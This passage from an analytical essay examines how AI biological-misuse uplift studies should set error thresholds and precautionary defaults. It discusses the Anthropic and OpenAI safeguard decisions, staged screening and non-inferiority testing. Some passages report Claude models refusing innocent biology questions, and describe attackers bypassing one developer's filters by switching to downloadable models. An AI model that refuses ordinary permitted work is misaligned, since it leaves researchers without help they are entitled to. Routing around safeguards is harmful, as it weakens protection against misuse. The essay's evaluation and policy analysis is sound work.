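The success rate with ChatGPT was three times as high as without it by the first definition, but only a third higher by the second. Neither figure is reliable with so few people, but the choice of definition would matter in a larger study too. The first definition suits an attacker who has only one chance, and the second suits one who can try again. Staff also gave some help to participants in both groups who got stuck, which may have hidden part of the benefit of having a model.

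Researchers also affect the miss rate when they choose how hard a task is, before they analyze any data. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody can finish with the internet alone, since a task that most people can finish leaves little room for uplift. Hong and colleagues found that a task that is too hard even with AI also reduces power. A regulator who sees only the final result can't correct for unreported choices.

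### The case for shared conventions

If every team made these choices to suit its own values, readers would struggle to use the results. Wilholt, in *Collaborative Research, Scientific Communities, and the Social Diffusion of Trustworthiness*, defends shared conventions for this reason. He first shows that there is no single best method for finding the truth. A rapid HIV test of all 80 million people in Germany would find nearly all of the roughly 40,000 who have the virus, but it would also wrongly flag about 240,000 who don't. A fake test that always came out negative would make only 40,000 mistakes. It would be right more often and completely useless. (Declaring every AI model safe could also be right most of the time.)

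A good method has to balance the reliability of its positive results, the reliability of its negative results, and how often it gives a definite answer for the effort involved. The right balance depends on how much people value correct answers and how much harm they expect from mistakes, and scientists will disagree about both. If each scientist chose a personal balance, colleagues would have to guess at that scientist's values before they could interpret the result. A shared convention removes this guesswork even if it is partly arbitrary, just as it matters less which side of the road people drive on than that they all use the same one. Readers who would have preferred a different balance can still use the result, because they know which balance the researchers used.

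Conventions also make some kinds of bias easier to spot. *The Limits of Conventional Justification* (Ohnesorge, 2020) describes one of Wilholt's examples, industry-funded safety studies of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. Bisphenol A is toxic because it resembles estrogen, but the studies used a strain of rats known to be insensitive to estrogen, and they found no harm. If researchers may set any standard they can justify by its consequences, the companies could have defended the choice of rats by pointing to the value of plastics. Wilholt can call the choice biased because it broke the field's convention to make a preferred result more likely.

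Ohnesorge objects that a convention can itself be bad at finding harm. He cites an estimate that drug companies leave 95 percent of first-phase trial results unpublished, which breaks no convention but hides evidence of side effects. Publishing those results would make harms easier to detect without making benefits harder to detect. He concludes that scientists should treat a convention as provisional and replace it when evidence shows that another works better.

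This objection applies strongly to misuse studies. Wilholt's argument supports a shared standard but not 5 percent in particular, and researchers could agree on a different one for studies of dangerous tasks. A shared alpha also makes only the rate of false alarms predictable, so a reader who knows only that a study used a 5 percent threshold can't tell what a negative result means. A developer that wants a reassuring result can run a small study without breaking the convention. A useful convention would also have to fix the size of uplift that a study must be able to detect and the highest acceptable chance of missing it.

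### A stricter threshold or a justified one

Benjamin, Berger and colleagues (2017), in *Redefine statistical significance*, proposed keeping a common threshold but making it stricter, so that claims of new discoveries would require a p-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05. They calculated that, under reasonable assumptions, a two-sided p-value of 0.05 means the data are only about 2.5 to 3.4 times as probable if there is an effect as if there is none. For a p-value of 0.005, the range is 14 to 26. They also estimated that if false hypotheses outnumber true ones ten to one, at least a third of significant results at the 0.05 threshold are false alarms, however large the studies are. At 0.005, the minimum falls to 5 percent.

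In *Justify Your Alpha* (2018), Lakens and 87 co-authors objected that the 0.005 threshold proposed by Benjamin and colleagues would replace one arbitrary number with another. Benjamin and colleagues had pointed out that psychology findings with p-values below 0.005 held up in repeat studies about twice as often as those between 0.005 and 0.05. But the p-value for that comparison was 0.015, so by the proposed standard it was only suggestive. Lakens and colleagues recommended that researchers choose alpha before collecting data and explain their choice, ideally by comparing costs and benefits. The best value could be above or below 0.05. They also wanted researchers to stop calling results "statistically significant".

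The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Benjamin and colleagues accept that the right threshold depends on how likely an effect is and how serious the two errors are relative to each other, but they think readers still benefit from a consistent default. They also wrote that their proposal was about "standards of evidence, not standards for policy action".

In misuse studies, a threshold that makes published discoveries more reliable can make safety decisions worse. If 1,100 models, 100 of them dangerous, were each tested in a one-sided study, the conventional error rates would result in 50 false alarms and 20 missed dangerous models. A threshold of 0.005 with the same number of participants would result in only five false alarms but 54 missed dangerous models. The stricter threshold would be better only if a miss were less than about 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

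Larger studies could make up for the lost power. Lakens and colleagues note that a one-sided study needs 88 percent more participants to keep 80 percent power at the stricter alpha of 0.5 percent. But researchers who could recruit that many extra people could instead leave alpha at 5 percent and reduce the miss rate from 20 percent to about 4 percent.

### Which errors set bad precedents?

In May 2026, Gipiškis and colleagues' *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a set of 33 guidelines, adopted the 0.005 threshold for new causal claims. Their main reason is that false positives "set bad precedents" in a young field. They add that researchers can analyze these trials in many ways, and that the results can affect high-stakes deployment decisions.

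The guidelines cover all kinds of AI trials, and the reason is a good one for many of them. If an early trial wrongly reported that an AI tutor helped children learn, schools might buy it and other researchers might spend years building on the result. Waiting for stronger evidence would usually do little harm.

In misuse research, a false negative can set a bad precedent too. Some readers took the non-significant results from RAND and OpenAI as evidence that language models don't increase the risk of a biological attack. Nobody knows whether the models in those studies gave real uplift, but the results were too weak to support that conclusion. A stricter threshold protects only against overestimating AI, and Gipiškis and colleagues themselves warn that underestimating it can lead to complacency and too little investment in safety.

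The argument for a 0.005 threshold still has some force here, because a false alarm could make people less willing to act on the next one. But that is a reason to weigh false alarms against missed dangers, and a threshold of 0.005 puts nearly all the weight on avoiding false alarms.

Gipiškis and colleagues soften the threshold elsewhere in their guidelines by asking researchers to treat p-values as a continuous measure of evidence, with labels such as "suggestive" and "strong", and to report effect sizes with 95 percent intervals. When there is no better benchmark, they recommend planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Detecting an effect that small with 80 percent power and a two-sided alpha of 0.005 takes about 170 to 300 people per arm, at least twice as many as Hong and colleagues had. A team that followed all of this advice would run a much better study than most so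 far, but a team with a small budget might adopt the threshold without recruiting enough people.

One exception in the guidelines also works against misuse studies by allowing a looser threshold in preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. Someone trying to minimize expected harm would set a stricter threshold for large studies than for small ones, because a large study is unlikely to miss a real effect even under a strict threshold, while a small study could easily miss one.

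Gipiškis and colleagues haven't yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research, and they call for versions adapted to particular fields. A version for misuse studies should set the smallest uplift that would matter and the highest acceptable chance of missing it before choosing alpha.

### Doing without a test

Romero-Severson and colleagues would avoid the dispute over alpha by not testing hypotheses at all. They argue that a formal test of uplift doesn't make sense because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record the kinds of mistakes people make at each stage and watch how those people use the model.

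This was clearly right for their own pilot. With five people in each arm, the ChatGPT arm would have needed at least four more successes than the internet arm to reach the 5 percent threshold. To reach 0.5 percent, everyone in the ChatGPT arm would have had to succeed and no one in the internet arm.

The observations also revealed something a p-value would not have. In early trial runs, a version of ChatGPT that could process video often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that AI help often fails when people operate equipment, and that developers could therefore limit help at that point, for instance by having models refuse to give instructions for particular machines.

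Their advice on sample size is less convincing. Their rule of thumb for the minimum number of people with AI access is 1 divided by the chance that an attacker would give up after a failed attempt. If that chance is 1 percent, the study needs at least 100 people, which is meant to let it detect uplift that occurs about 1 percent of the time. But if 1 percent of people succeed, a group of 100 has a 37 percent chance of containing no successes. Reducing that chance to 5 percent would take about 300 people. Even a descriptive study can miss a danger, and readers may not realize how easily this can happen if the study doesn't state an error rate.

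The larger problem is that if the study provides only descriptions, the release decision rests on somebody's overall impression of the notes, the chat logs and a handful of successes. That person still has some threshold in mind, but nobody else can examine it or check that it stayed the same from one model to the next. Rudner warned that scientists who make value judgments this way, "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly", leave an essential part of their method out of control.

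For the longer term, Romero-Severson and colleagues propose a few large studies, possibly by a consortium, to find out where uplift happens. Researchers could then turn the findings into automated tests quick enough to run on every new model. This plan is sensible because a laboratory study can take months and models change quickly. But someone would still have to choose the score that triggers safeguards, which raises the same question about error rates.

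### Separating the report from the decision

The most promising way to combine these positions is to separate the evidence from the rule for acting on it. Researchers would report every misuse study in the same form, with the number of successes in each arm, the estimated uplift, a 95 percent interval, and the results under other reasonable definitions of success. Before the study starts, whoever is accountable for the release would publish a rule that sets how much uplift triggers each safeguard and how strong the evidence must be, along with the losses and probabilities they assumed.

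This would give readers the predictability that Wilholt wants, while letting people with different things at stake use the same evidence, as Jeffrey wanted. For example, suppose Hong and colleagues' 95 percent interval for uplift on a typical task, which ran from 0.74-fold to 2.62-fold, had come from a planned analysis. A developer might have committed to adding a cheap filter if the interval included a doubling, and to delaying the release only if the whole interval was above 1. It would then add the filter but not delay the release. No one would need to argue about whether the result was significant.

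Some value judgments would remain in the report. The philosopher Gregor Betz has argued that scientists can keep such judgments out of their findings by stating all the uncertainties openly. Ohnesorge describes how hard this has been for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, despite its detailed guidance on reporting uncertainty. In one report, its scientists made no prediction about the melting of the West Antarctic ice sheet because they had excluded a study that hadn't yet passed peer review. Excluding it reduced the risk of a false alarm but raised the risk of a miss. Researchers on an uplift study make similar decisions, such as whether to count people who skipped sessions. Reporting the results both ways helps, but researchers can't report every alternative.

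A published rule can still be unfair, because the two kinds of error harm different people. In Douglas's dioxin example, too much regulation costs industry money, while too little harms public health. Similarly, a developer pays much of the cost of unnecessary safeguards, while the public would suffer most of the harm from a missed danger. A developer that openly gives too little weight to missed dangers is easier to criticize than one that does so privately, but someone outside the company still needs the power to object. Separating the study from the rule also achieves little if the same company designs the study, pays for it and sets the rule.

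The rule also has to cover inconclusive results. The interval from the laboratory trial runs from a loss to more than a doubling, so it is compatible with either a harmless or a dangerous model. Even with an accurate report of the interval, the developer still needs the rule to decide which of the two to assume.

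## What should be assumed when a study gives no clear answer?

After an inconclusive study, a developer can assume the model is harmless until it is shown to be dangerous, or dangerous until it is shown to be harmless. Researchers who run an ordinary significance test and report "no uplift" have in effect assumed it is harmless. Assuming it is dangerous is a precautionary default, meaning that safeguards apply unless evidence shows they are unnecessary. Lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about whether such defaults, known as the precautionary principle, make sense, mostly in disputes over pollution and new technologies.

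### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle has many versions. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This version is weak because it only removes an excuse for doing nothing. A group of scientists, lawyers and activists who met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, in 1998 adopted a stronger one, which calls for precautions whenever an activity raises a threat of harm and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

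Under the weak version, a developer can't skip a cheap filter just because its uplift study found no significant difference. Under the strong version, it can't release the model without safeguards, and perhaps can't release it at all, until it shows that the model is harmless.

In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepted the weak version of the precautionary principle but argued that the strong version forbids every option. Approving a new drug risks side effects, and refusing it risks leaving patients untreated, so a regulator can do neither if any threat of harm rules out a choice. The same problem arises with an AI model that might help an attacker but might also help someone develop a vaccine. Sunstein thought people find the strong version useful only because they notice some risks, usually the new or vivid ones, and overlook others.

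This objection seems decisive against the strong version as a general rule, but it doesn't rule out precaution against a particular danger. Sunstein himself supported a narrower principle for catastrophic risks whose probabilities nobody can estimate, as long as people also consider the costs and dangers of the precautions.

### When avoiding the worst case is reasonable

In his 2006 paper *A Core Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to identify when people should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. He took three conditions from John Rawls. People must have little reliable information about the probabilities, they must care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes they can't accept. Gardiner added that the outcomes must be realistic, so that far-fetched disasters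 don't count.

AI misuse only partly meets the condition about probabilities. Experts' estimates of the risk differ 200-fold, and nobody knows how many people would attempt an attack. But a range of 1 to 30 percent for the chance that a new model is dangerous is still informative, and each good study narrows it. A developer with a large, well-run trial has less reason to ignore the probabilities than one with no trial.

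Whether people care about the benefits they give up depends on the precaution. If a developer blocks dangerous questions about pathogens, someone who never asks about pathogens loses almost nothing, so this precaution keeps nearly all of the model's value. A year's delay, or a model that refuses to discuss biology, would be a great loss to medical researchers, and few people would call it unimportant.

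An epidemic that kills millions is clearly unacceptable, but the cautious option also has to prevent it. One developer's filter may not do so if attackers can switch to another model. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post on the blog bede.im, describes how easy switching is. Claude Opus 5.5 refused, on biosecurity grounds, to answer a question about a technique for preparing patient samples. Models that anyone can download answered it, and a molecular biologist rated two of their answers above one from the earlier Claude Opus 5. The question was innocent, so this is evidence of how convenient switching is, not how dangerous, but an attacker could switch just as easily.

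A model that outperforms virologists at troubleshooting meets the realism condition because it poses a credible threat, unlike a spelling checker. This condition deals with Pascal's mugging more directly than a cap on losses does. But Gardiner set no exact boundary between credible and far-fetched outcomes, so developers have to set one themselves.

Taken together, the conditions support narrow, inexpensive safeguards on the most capable models much better than they support long delays.

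### Keeping precautions in proportion

Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, answered Sunstein in his 2015 book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* by requiring precautions to be proportional to the threat. Proportionality requires consistency, which means that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also forbid it. It also requires efficiency, which means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

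A developer has to apply the consistency test with the same standard of evidence for harms from misuse and harms from safeguards. If it accepts a speculative chain of events from a chatbot to an epidemic, it also has to accept equally speculative chains from its safeguards to a disaster. Even a narrow filter fails by a very loose standard, because it might refuse the one question that would have led to a cure. The filter passes by a stricter standard that counts only harms many experts consider plausible. A long delay in releasing a model that vaccine researchers would use might fail by either standard.

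The efficiency test concerns how precautions are designed. Anthropic and OpenAI both planned to let vetted organizations past some of their biology filters, which reduces the burden of precaution without giving everyone the same access. Other choices look less efficient. According to bede.im, an earlier version of Claude Opus refused to explain a basic term in DNA analysis in the same week that it freely discussed the genetics of dangerous viruses. This is one researcher's experience, but a filter that behaves this way blocks harmless questions while providing little protection.

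### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic faced this choice in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections it had not used for any earlier release. They included stronger security against theft of the model and filters that block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic's policy required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make or use weapons of mass destruction.

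Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 reached that threshold. It "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard", so it adopted the standard "as a precautionary measure". This was consistent with its existing policy, which allowed the lower standard only for models whose abilities were "sufficiently far below" the threshold.

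Part of the evidence came from an uplift study in which groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days writing a plan for obtaining a biological weapon. Anthropic reported average scores of 25 percent for people with only the internet, 42 percent for those who also had the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and 63 percent for those with Opus 4, with safeguards removed. The average score with Opus 4 was 2.53 times the score with only the internet. Anthropic had decided that a multiple of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk.

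The result for Opus 4 was on the acceptable side of the threshold, but Anthropic added the safeguards anyway, which was reasonable because the study had so few participants. Anthropic reported the averages for the internet and Opus 4 groups, each plus or minus 13 percentage points. Whether those figures are standard deviations, standard errors or 95 percent intervals, a rough calculation gives a range for the multiple that extends to at least 3.5. The study left little doubt that the model helped people write plans, but it didn't show whether the help was large enough to matter.

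Anthropic was less cautious about Sonnet 4, which it released under the lower standard. If the plus-or-minus figures are 95 percent intervals, the range for Sonnet 4 extends to about 3.0, so the uplift study alone wouldn't quite have cleared it. In two sets of automated virology tasks, Anthropic treated scores below 50 percent as ruling the danger out, scores above 80 percent as ruling it in, and anything between as a reason for more testing. Sonnet 4 scored 55 and 64 percent, both in the middle range, while Opus 4 scored 83 and 72 percent. Anthropic also relied partly on outside experts, who found Sonnet 4 similar to an older model and clearly weaker than Opus 4. The decision may well have been right, but it was a judgment about the evidence as a whole. A developer that always applied safeguards after an unclear result would have applied them to both models.

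Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, assessed Anthropic's decision a month later. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined biological testing at eight AI developers and found no published sign that four of them had done any. They concluded that the existing tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that Anthropic was "largely justified" in adding the safeguards.

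These two conclusions are consistent because the tests were better at ruling danger out than at confirming it. A model that did badly on a biology benchmark (a standard set of test questions) would probably not help an attacker much, but a high score didn't show that a model would, because the questions left out manual skill, access to a laboratory and much else. By 2025 the leading models did well on nearly all the benchmarks, so the tests could no longer rule the danger out. Ho and Berg also questioned Anthropic's uplift thresholds. The company hadn't published its scoring guide or explained where the thresholds came from, and reaching five times a baseline of 25 percent would require an impossible score of 125 percent.

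If developers added safeguards whenever they couldn't rule out a danger, poor tests would lead to more safeguards than good ones, which is an odd incentive. Failing to rule out a danger is not enough on its own to justify an expensive precaution, though it may be enough to justify the filters. Under the cost estimates used earlier, a $5 million filter was worth adding in eight of nine combinations of probability and harm, so a developer that rejected the precautionary principle and minimized expected loss would usually have made the same choice as Anthropic.

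### OpenAI and ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI classified it as "High" in biology and chemistry under its policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). That rating means a model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the agent could do this, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". Earlier models had already been close to the threshold. Each new model was only slightly better than the last, and OpenAI reasoned that many small improvements could take a model past the threshold without any one of them looking important.

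A good reason not to rely only on significance tests is that they can miss small improvements that add up. If a company compares each model with the one before, and each study is too small to detect a slight improvement, it could find "no significant difference" ten times in a row even though the total change was large.

OpenAI based the decision on automated tests, outside assessments, and the opinions of seven experts, not on an uplift study of the unrestricted model. Each expert spent three to five hours with a version that had no safeguards. The experts saw the most potential for uplift among graduate students and researchers with some laboratory experience. They thought complete beginners would still need practical skills, and that the model's mistakes could delay even a semi-experienced person by months.

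OpenAI ran an experiment with novices to test ChatGPT agent's safeguards. People with a scientific education outside biology answered two quizzes on dangerous topics, one using ChatGPT agent with its safeguards on and one without any AI. On one topic, the average score was 50.5 percent with ChatGPT agent and 44.7 percent without it. On the other, the average was 36.9 percent with ChatGPT agent and 37.8 percent without it. OpenAI planned the study to detect an effect of 0.6 standard deviations, which it called large, and concluded that the system had no effect of that size.

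Calculated from the published scores, the first difference is about 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval that extends to nearly 0.7. A moderate effect on that topic is therefore quite possible, even with the safeguards on. OpenAI's summary in the same document, that novices "were unable to gain significant uplift", is stronger than this result supports. But OpenAI had already applied the safeguards, so missing a real effect in this study could at most have hidden a weakness in them. Missing one would have been far more serious if OpenAI had used the study to decide whether safeguards were needed at all.

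The decision won some praise. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called it a model for other developers. An OpenAI staff member told Fortune (2025) that releasing the system without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", although nobody could say for sure that it would enable a novice to cause severe harm.

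### The companies' practice in 2026

Both companies have since made such decisions routinely. OpenAI used almost the same wording for the reasoning version of GPT-5. In 2026, it classified GPT-5.5 Instant as High, the first time it had done so for a model in its Instant line.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, reports that the company commits to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. In May, Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8 and includes procedures for publishing risk reports and having outsiders review them. In its assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat the model as having" the ability to help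 with known weapons, but not with novel ones, and kept the ASL-3 protections.

The phrase "treat as having" usefully separates what a company believes from how it acts. It also makes the default hard to reverse. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it might turn the protections off if it found that Opus 4 did not need them. But each new model is more capable than the last, and a company that has already paid for its filters has little reason to spend months proving that one model doesn't need them.

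### A sensitive screen, then a stricter test

Developers can also respond in stages. Doctors often use a cheap test that catches nearly every case of a disease, then give a more accurate one to the people who test positive. Developers could similarly add inexpensive safeguards when a model fails the first test and save expensive ones, such as a delay, for models that also fail the second.

The table shows the average results of four approaches for 100 hypothetical models, 10 of which are dangerous. The first two use a single study of the same size and differ only in the cut-off. The last two start with the sensitive study, then retest the models it flags.

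| Approach | Dangerous models missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One study: 5% false positives, 20% misses | 2 | 4.5 |
| One study: 20% false positives, 5% misses | 0.5 | 18 |
| Sensitive study, then a second with 5% and 20% | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Sensitive study, then a larger one with 5% and 1% | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Switching from the conventional study to the sensitive one prevents 1.5 misses and adds 13.5 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm.

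The third row shows how a second test can go wrong. The sensitive study flags 9.5 dangerous models and 18 harmless ones. A conventional study then clears a fifth of the dangerous ones, so the developer misses more than it would have with the conventional study alone. The second test has to be very unlikely to miss a dangerous model, because it can clear models that the first test flagged. In the fourth row, it misses only 1 percent of dangerous models. This takes about two and a half times as many participants per study as a conventional study, but only 27.5 models need it, on average. The two stages together would use about 30 percent fewer participants than giving every model a single study with equally low error rates.

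These figures assume that errors at the two stages are independent. If both stages used similar tasks, a harmless model that triggered a false alarm in the first would be more likely to trigger another in the second.

OpenAI built the filters for ChatGPT agent along similar lines. A fast first filter looks for anything related to biology, and OpenAI set it to catch at least 95 percent of such content. A slower model then judges whether the content is dangerous. On deliberately difficult examples, this model caught 84 percent of the dangerous content, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI said it preferred to catch as much as possible, even if this sometimes blocked safe uses. Few uplift researchers have said so openly which of the two errors they would rather make.

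Benchmarks are the obvious first screen for whole models. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that builds such tests, estimates in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* that developing one costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a large uplift study in a laboratory costs millions. But a screen is useful only if it clears some models. The leading models now beat experts on most of the older benchmarks, so those tests would flag nearly all of them, and each would then need the larger study. Until harder benchmarks replace the older ones, the precautionary default applies to almost every leading model.

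### Mistakes that can be undone

The right default also depends on whether the developer can correct a mistake. Luca Righetti helped run the 2025 laboratory trial, and in the lessons from it that METR published, he proposes running a trial about every six months. His proposal assumes that developers can tighten their safeguards after a release. He thinks a few months at a higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely, but not if the developer can't withdraw the release, if too much could go wrong between trials, or if the next trial is too far away.

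The earlier estimate of the avoidable harm from a dangerous model was $25 billion for six months of exposure. If a developer instead lets anyone download the model, and it remains the attackers' best source of help for three years, the cost of a miss rises to $150 billion. With a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous and a precaution that costs $3 billion, the cost ratio *K* falls from about 1.1 to 0.18. Always taking the precaution is then better than relying on a conventional study, which was the better choice at 1.1. The precaution would have to be withholding the model, since people who download it can remove any filters.

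Filters are easier to undo than delays, which is another reason to respond to unclear evidence with filters first. If a developer adds a filter and a good study later shows that the model is harmless, the developer can remove the filter, and users will have faced a few months of unnecessary refusals. After a delay, the developer can't give anyone back the lost time.

The risk of a delay is also one reason Righetti wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. He separates when to start work on a safeguard from when it has to be reliable. With the invented figures used earlier, a filter costs $5 million and a three-month delay costs $3 billion, so building the filter early pays off if the chance of needing it is above about one in 600. Anthropic did this with Opus 4. It had decided to prepare the ASL-3 protections after its previous model showed some improvement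 on biological tasks, partly to be ready in time and partly because it expected to need practice.

### How long a negative result lasts

Even a convincing negative result applies only to the models in the study. According to METR, four new leading models came out while Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial was running, so its finding of no significant uplift did not cover the newest models available when the trial ended.

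In the November 2026 reanalysis of that trial by SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez and colleagues re-examined one task. Of the 60 people in the AI arm who requested materials, 31 went wrong at the computer-based step, even though it took no manual skill and the researchers had expected AI to be especially useful there.

Twelve of the remaining 29 people finished the task. If all 60 had made workable choices and then succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been better at laboratory work. But it suggests that poor advice from the models was much of the obstacle, and the quality of that advice can change with every release.

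Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2026 models avoided several of the earlier mistakes and coped much better with badly written questions. This may explain why the trial's results seem to contradict those of SecureBio's specialists, who found in July 2025 that ChatGPT agent completed a similar computer-based design task almost perfectly in nearly every run. At least one system had the ability by then, but novices who asked the trial's models vague questions often didn't benefit from it.

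Newer models still make many mistakes on harder work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) tested whether models could design complete laboratory procedures in molecular biology. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6 percent overall. On the protocol-writing tasks, it solved 36 of 50 at least once in ten attempts, but a novice would have trouble telling which attempt was right. *BenchBench-Cloning* warns that current systems are convincing enough to mislead the people most likely to rely on them. A repeat of the 2025 trial could therefore find much more uplift, or find that people fail at a later step.

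A negative result can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change, because people may learn to use it better and other companies may build tools around it. METR notes that about 40 percent of participants in the trial never uploaded an image to get help, although doing so might have helped them solve problems at the bench.

The reassurance from a study can fade quickly. Suppose that a good study lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 to 2 percent, and that each new generation has a 5 percent chance of crossing the threshold if the one before it hadn't. The chance of danger is then about 7 percent for the next generation and 12 percent for the one after that, which is higher than the 10 percent before the study. At the pace of 2025 and 2026, two generations can take less than a year.

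Repeating a large trial for every model would be too slow and expensive. SecureBio suggests recording exactly where AI helped or misled the participants, then building benchmarks for those steps and running them on each new model. Rodriguez and colleagues have begun to do this. A developer could then keep relying on an old negative result as long as its new model did no better at the steps where the old one had failed. If the new model did better, the precautionary default would apply again until someone ran another trial.

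A positive result stays valid longer. A reader commenting on SecureBio's essay pointed out that if one model gives people uplift, a more capable successor presumably does too, so what's left to test is whether the safeguards hold.

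## Can a study show that uplift is too small to matter?

To lift a precautionary default, a developer needs evidence that a model's uplift is too small to matter. An ordinary uplift study is poorly suited to providing it, because a study with too few participants can miss real uplift. Drug companies face a similar problem when they have to show that a medicine doesn't cause heart attacks. They start by assuming that it does, and must collect enough data to rule that out.

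### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

On the most favorable task in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the AI arm's success rate was 13.5 percentage points higher, which was not a statistically significant difference. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 points lower to about 28 points higher. Reporting only "no significant difference" would leave out the possibility that the models produced about 28 extra successes for every hundred people.

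*Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* stresses that failing to reject the hypothesis of no difference does not necessarily support the conclusion that two things are equivalent. An effect can also differ from zero and still be small enough to ignore. For example, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measured how the software built around an AI model changes the model's scores on safety benchmarks, and treated 2 percentage points as the smallest change that could plausibly affect a deployment decision. One kind of software had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.017) that was reliably smaller than 2 points.

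With ordinary tests, poor measurement also helps a researcher who hopes to find nothing, because noisy data make a significant result less likely. *Statistical method for the determination of equivalence of automated test procedures* notes that equivalence tests don't have this flaw. Noise widens the confidence interval, and a wider interval rules out fewer effect sizes.

### Assuming the danger and ruling it out

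The non-inferiority test is the version that suits misuse studies. The name comes from medicine, where researchers use the test to show that a new treatment is not much worse than the existing one. Before a misuse study, researchers set a margin below which they would consider the uplift too small to matter. The null hypothesis is that the true uplift is at least as large as the margin. After the study, they calculate an upper confidence bound for the uplift. If the bound is below the margin, they reject the null hypothesis and clear the model. Otherwise, they continue to assume that the model is dangerous.

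Vaccaro and colleagues recommend following any non-significant uplift result with an equivalence test, using bounds fixed in advance. An equivalence test checks whether an effect lies between a lower and an upper bound. Misuse studies need only the upper bound, because a model that makes attackers less competent does not increase the danger.

Reversing the null hypothesis swaps the two errors. If a model's true uplift equals the margin, a one-sided 95 percent upper bound will fall below the margin only 5 percent of the time, and a model with a larger uplift is even less likely to pass. The 5 percent limit therefore applies to misses. Power is now the chance of clearing a harmless model, so with 80 percent power, one harmless model in five fails the test and keeps safeguards it doesn't need.

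The table compares the two tests in a study designed for the conventional error rates and in one with a quarter as many participants. In the table, a dangerous model is one whose uplift equals the margin.

| Study and test | Harmless models cleared | Dangerous models cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional size, ordinary test | 95% | 20% |
| Conventional size, non-inferiority test | 80% | 5% |
| Quarter of the participants, ordinary test | 95% | 66% |
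| Quarter of the participants, non-inferiority test | 34% | 5% |

Dangerous models are more likely to pass the ordinary test when the study is smaller, and the developer loses nothing by shrinking it. If the study uses the non-inferiority test instead, a small sample usually can't clear any model, even a safe one.

At a fixed sample size, reversing the test is the same as lowering the cut-off for reporting uplift. In the conventional-size study, the cut-off drops from 1.645 standard errors to 0.84. The lower cut-off is the best choice when the cost ratio *K* is about 0.37, compared with about 2.7 for the ordinary test. Choosing the reversed test therefore also implies a judgment about *K*. When *K* is 0.1 or lower, even a 5 percent chance of clearing a dangerous model is too high for a study of that size.

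### What the laboratory trial can rule out

In the trial's main outcome, 4 of 77 people in the AI arm and 5 of 76 in the internet arm completed the core sequence, a difference of −1.4 percentage points. With so few successes, the usual formula for a confidence interval is unreliable. Newcombe's method works better, because it starts from a separate interval for each arm. These run from 2.0 to 12.6 percent for the AI arm and from 2.8 to 14.5 percent for the internet arm. The largest plausible uplift combines the distance from the AI arm's rate up to its upper limit with the distance from the internet arm's rate down to its lower limit:

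−1.4 + √((12.6 − 5.2)² + (6.6 − 2.8)²) = 6.9 percentage points

The 95 percent interval runs from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9, so the trial meets a margin of 10 points but not one of 5. Even under the looser one-sided 5 percent test, the upper bound is 5.4 points, still above 5.

The answer also depends on whether the margin is a difference or a ratio. Hong and colleagues reported that the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval includes a doubling but excludes a fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect of safety concern. But if 6.6 percent of novices succeed without AI, a fivefold increase would mean that a third succeed with it, and few people would want to wait for that before adding safeguards.

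Since the margin matters this much, researchers could report the smallest margin their data support and let readers compare it with their own. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this in a study of what language models can report about their own workings. For the laboratory trial, the smallest margin would be 5.4 points at the 5 percent level. A developer would still have to commit to a margin beforehand. Otherwise, it could decide after seeing the result that 5.4 points was small enough.

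### How many people it would take

If a model is harmless and the success rate in both arms is 6 percent, the number of people needed per arm to rule out a 5-point uplift with 80 percent power is about

(1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 0.05² = 280
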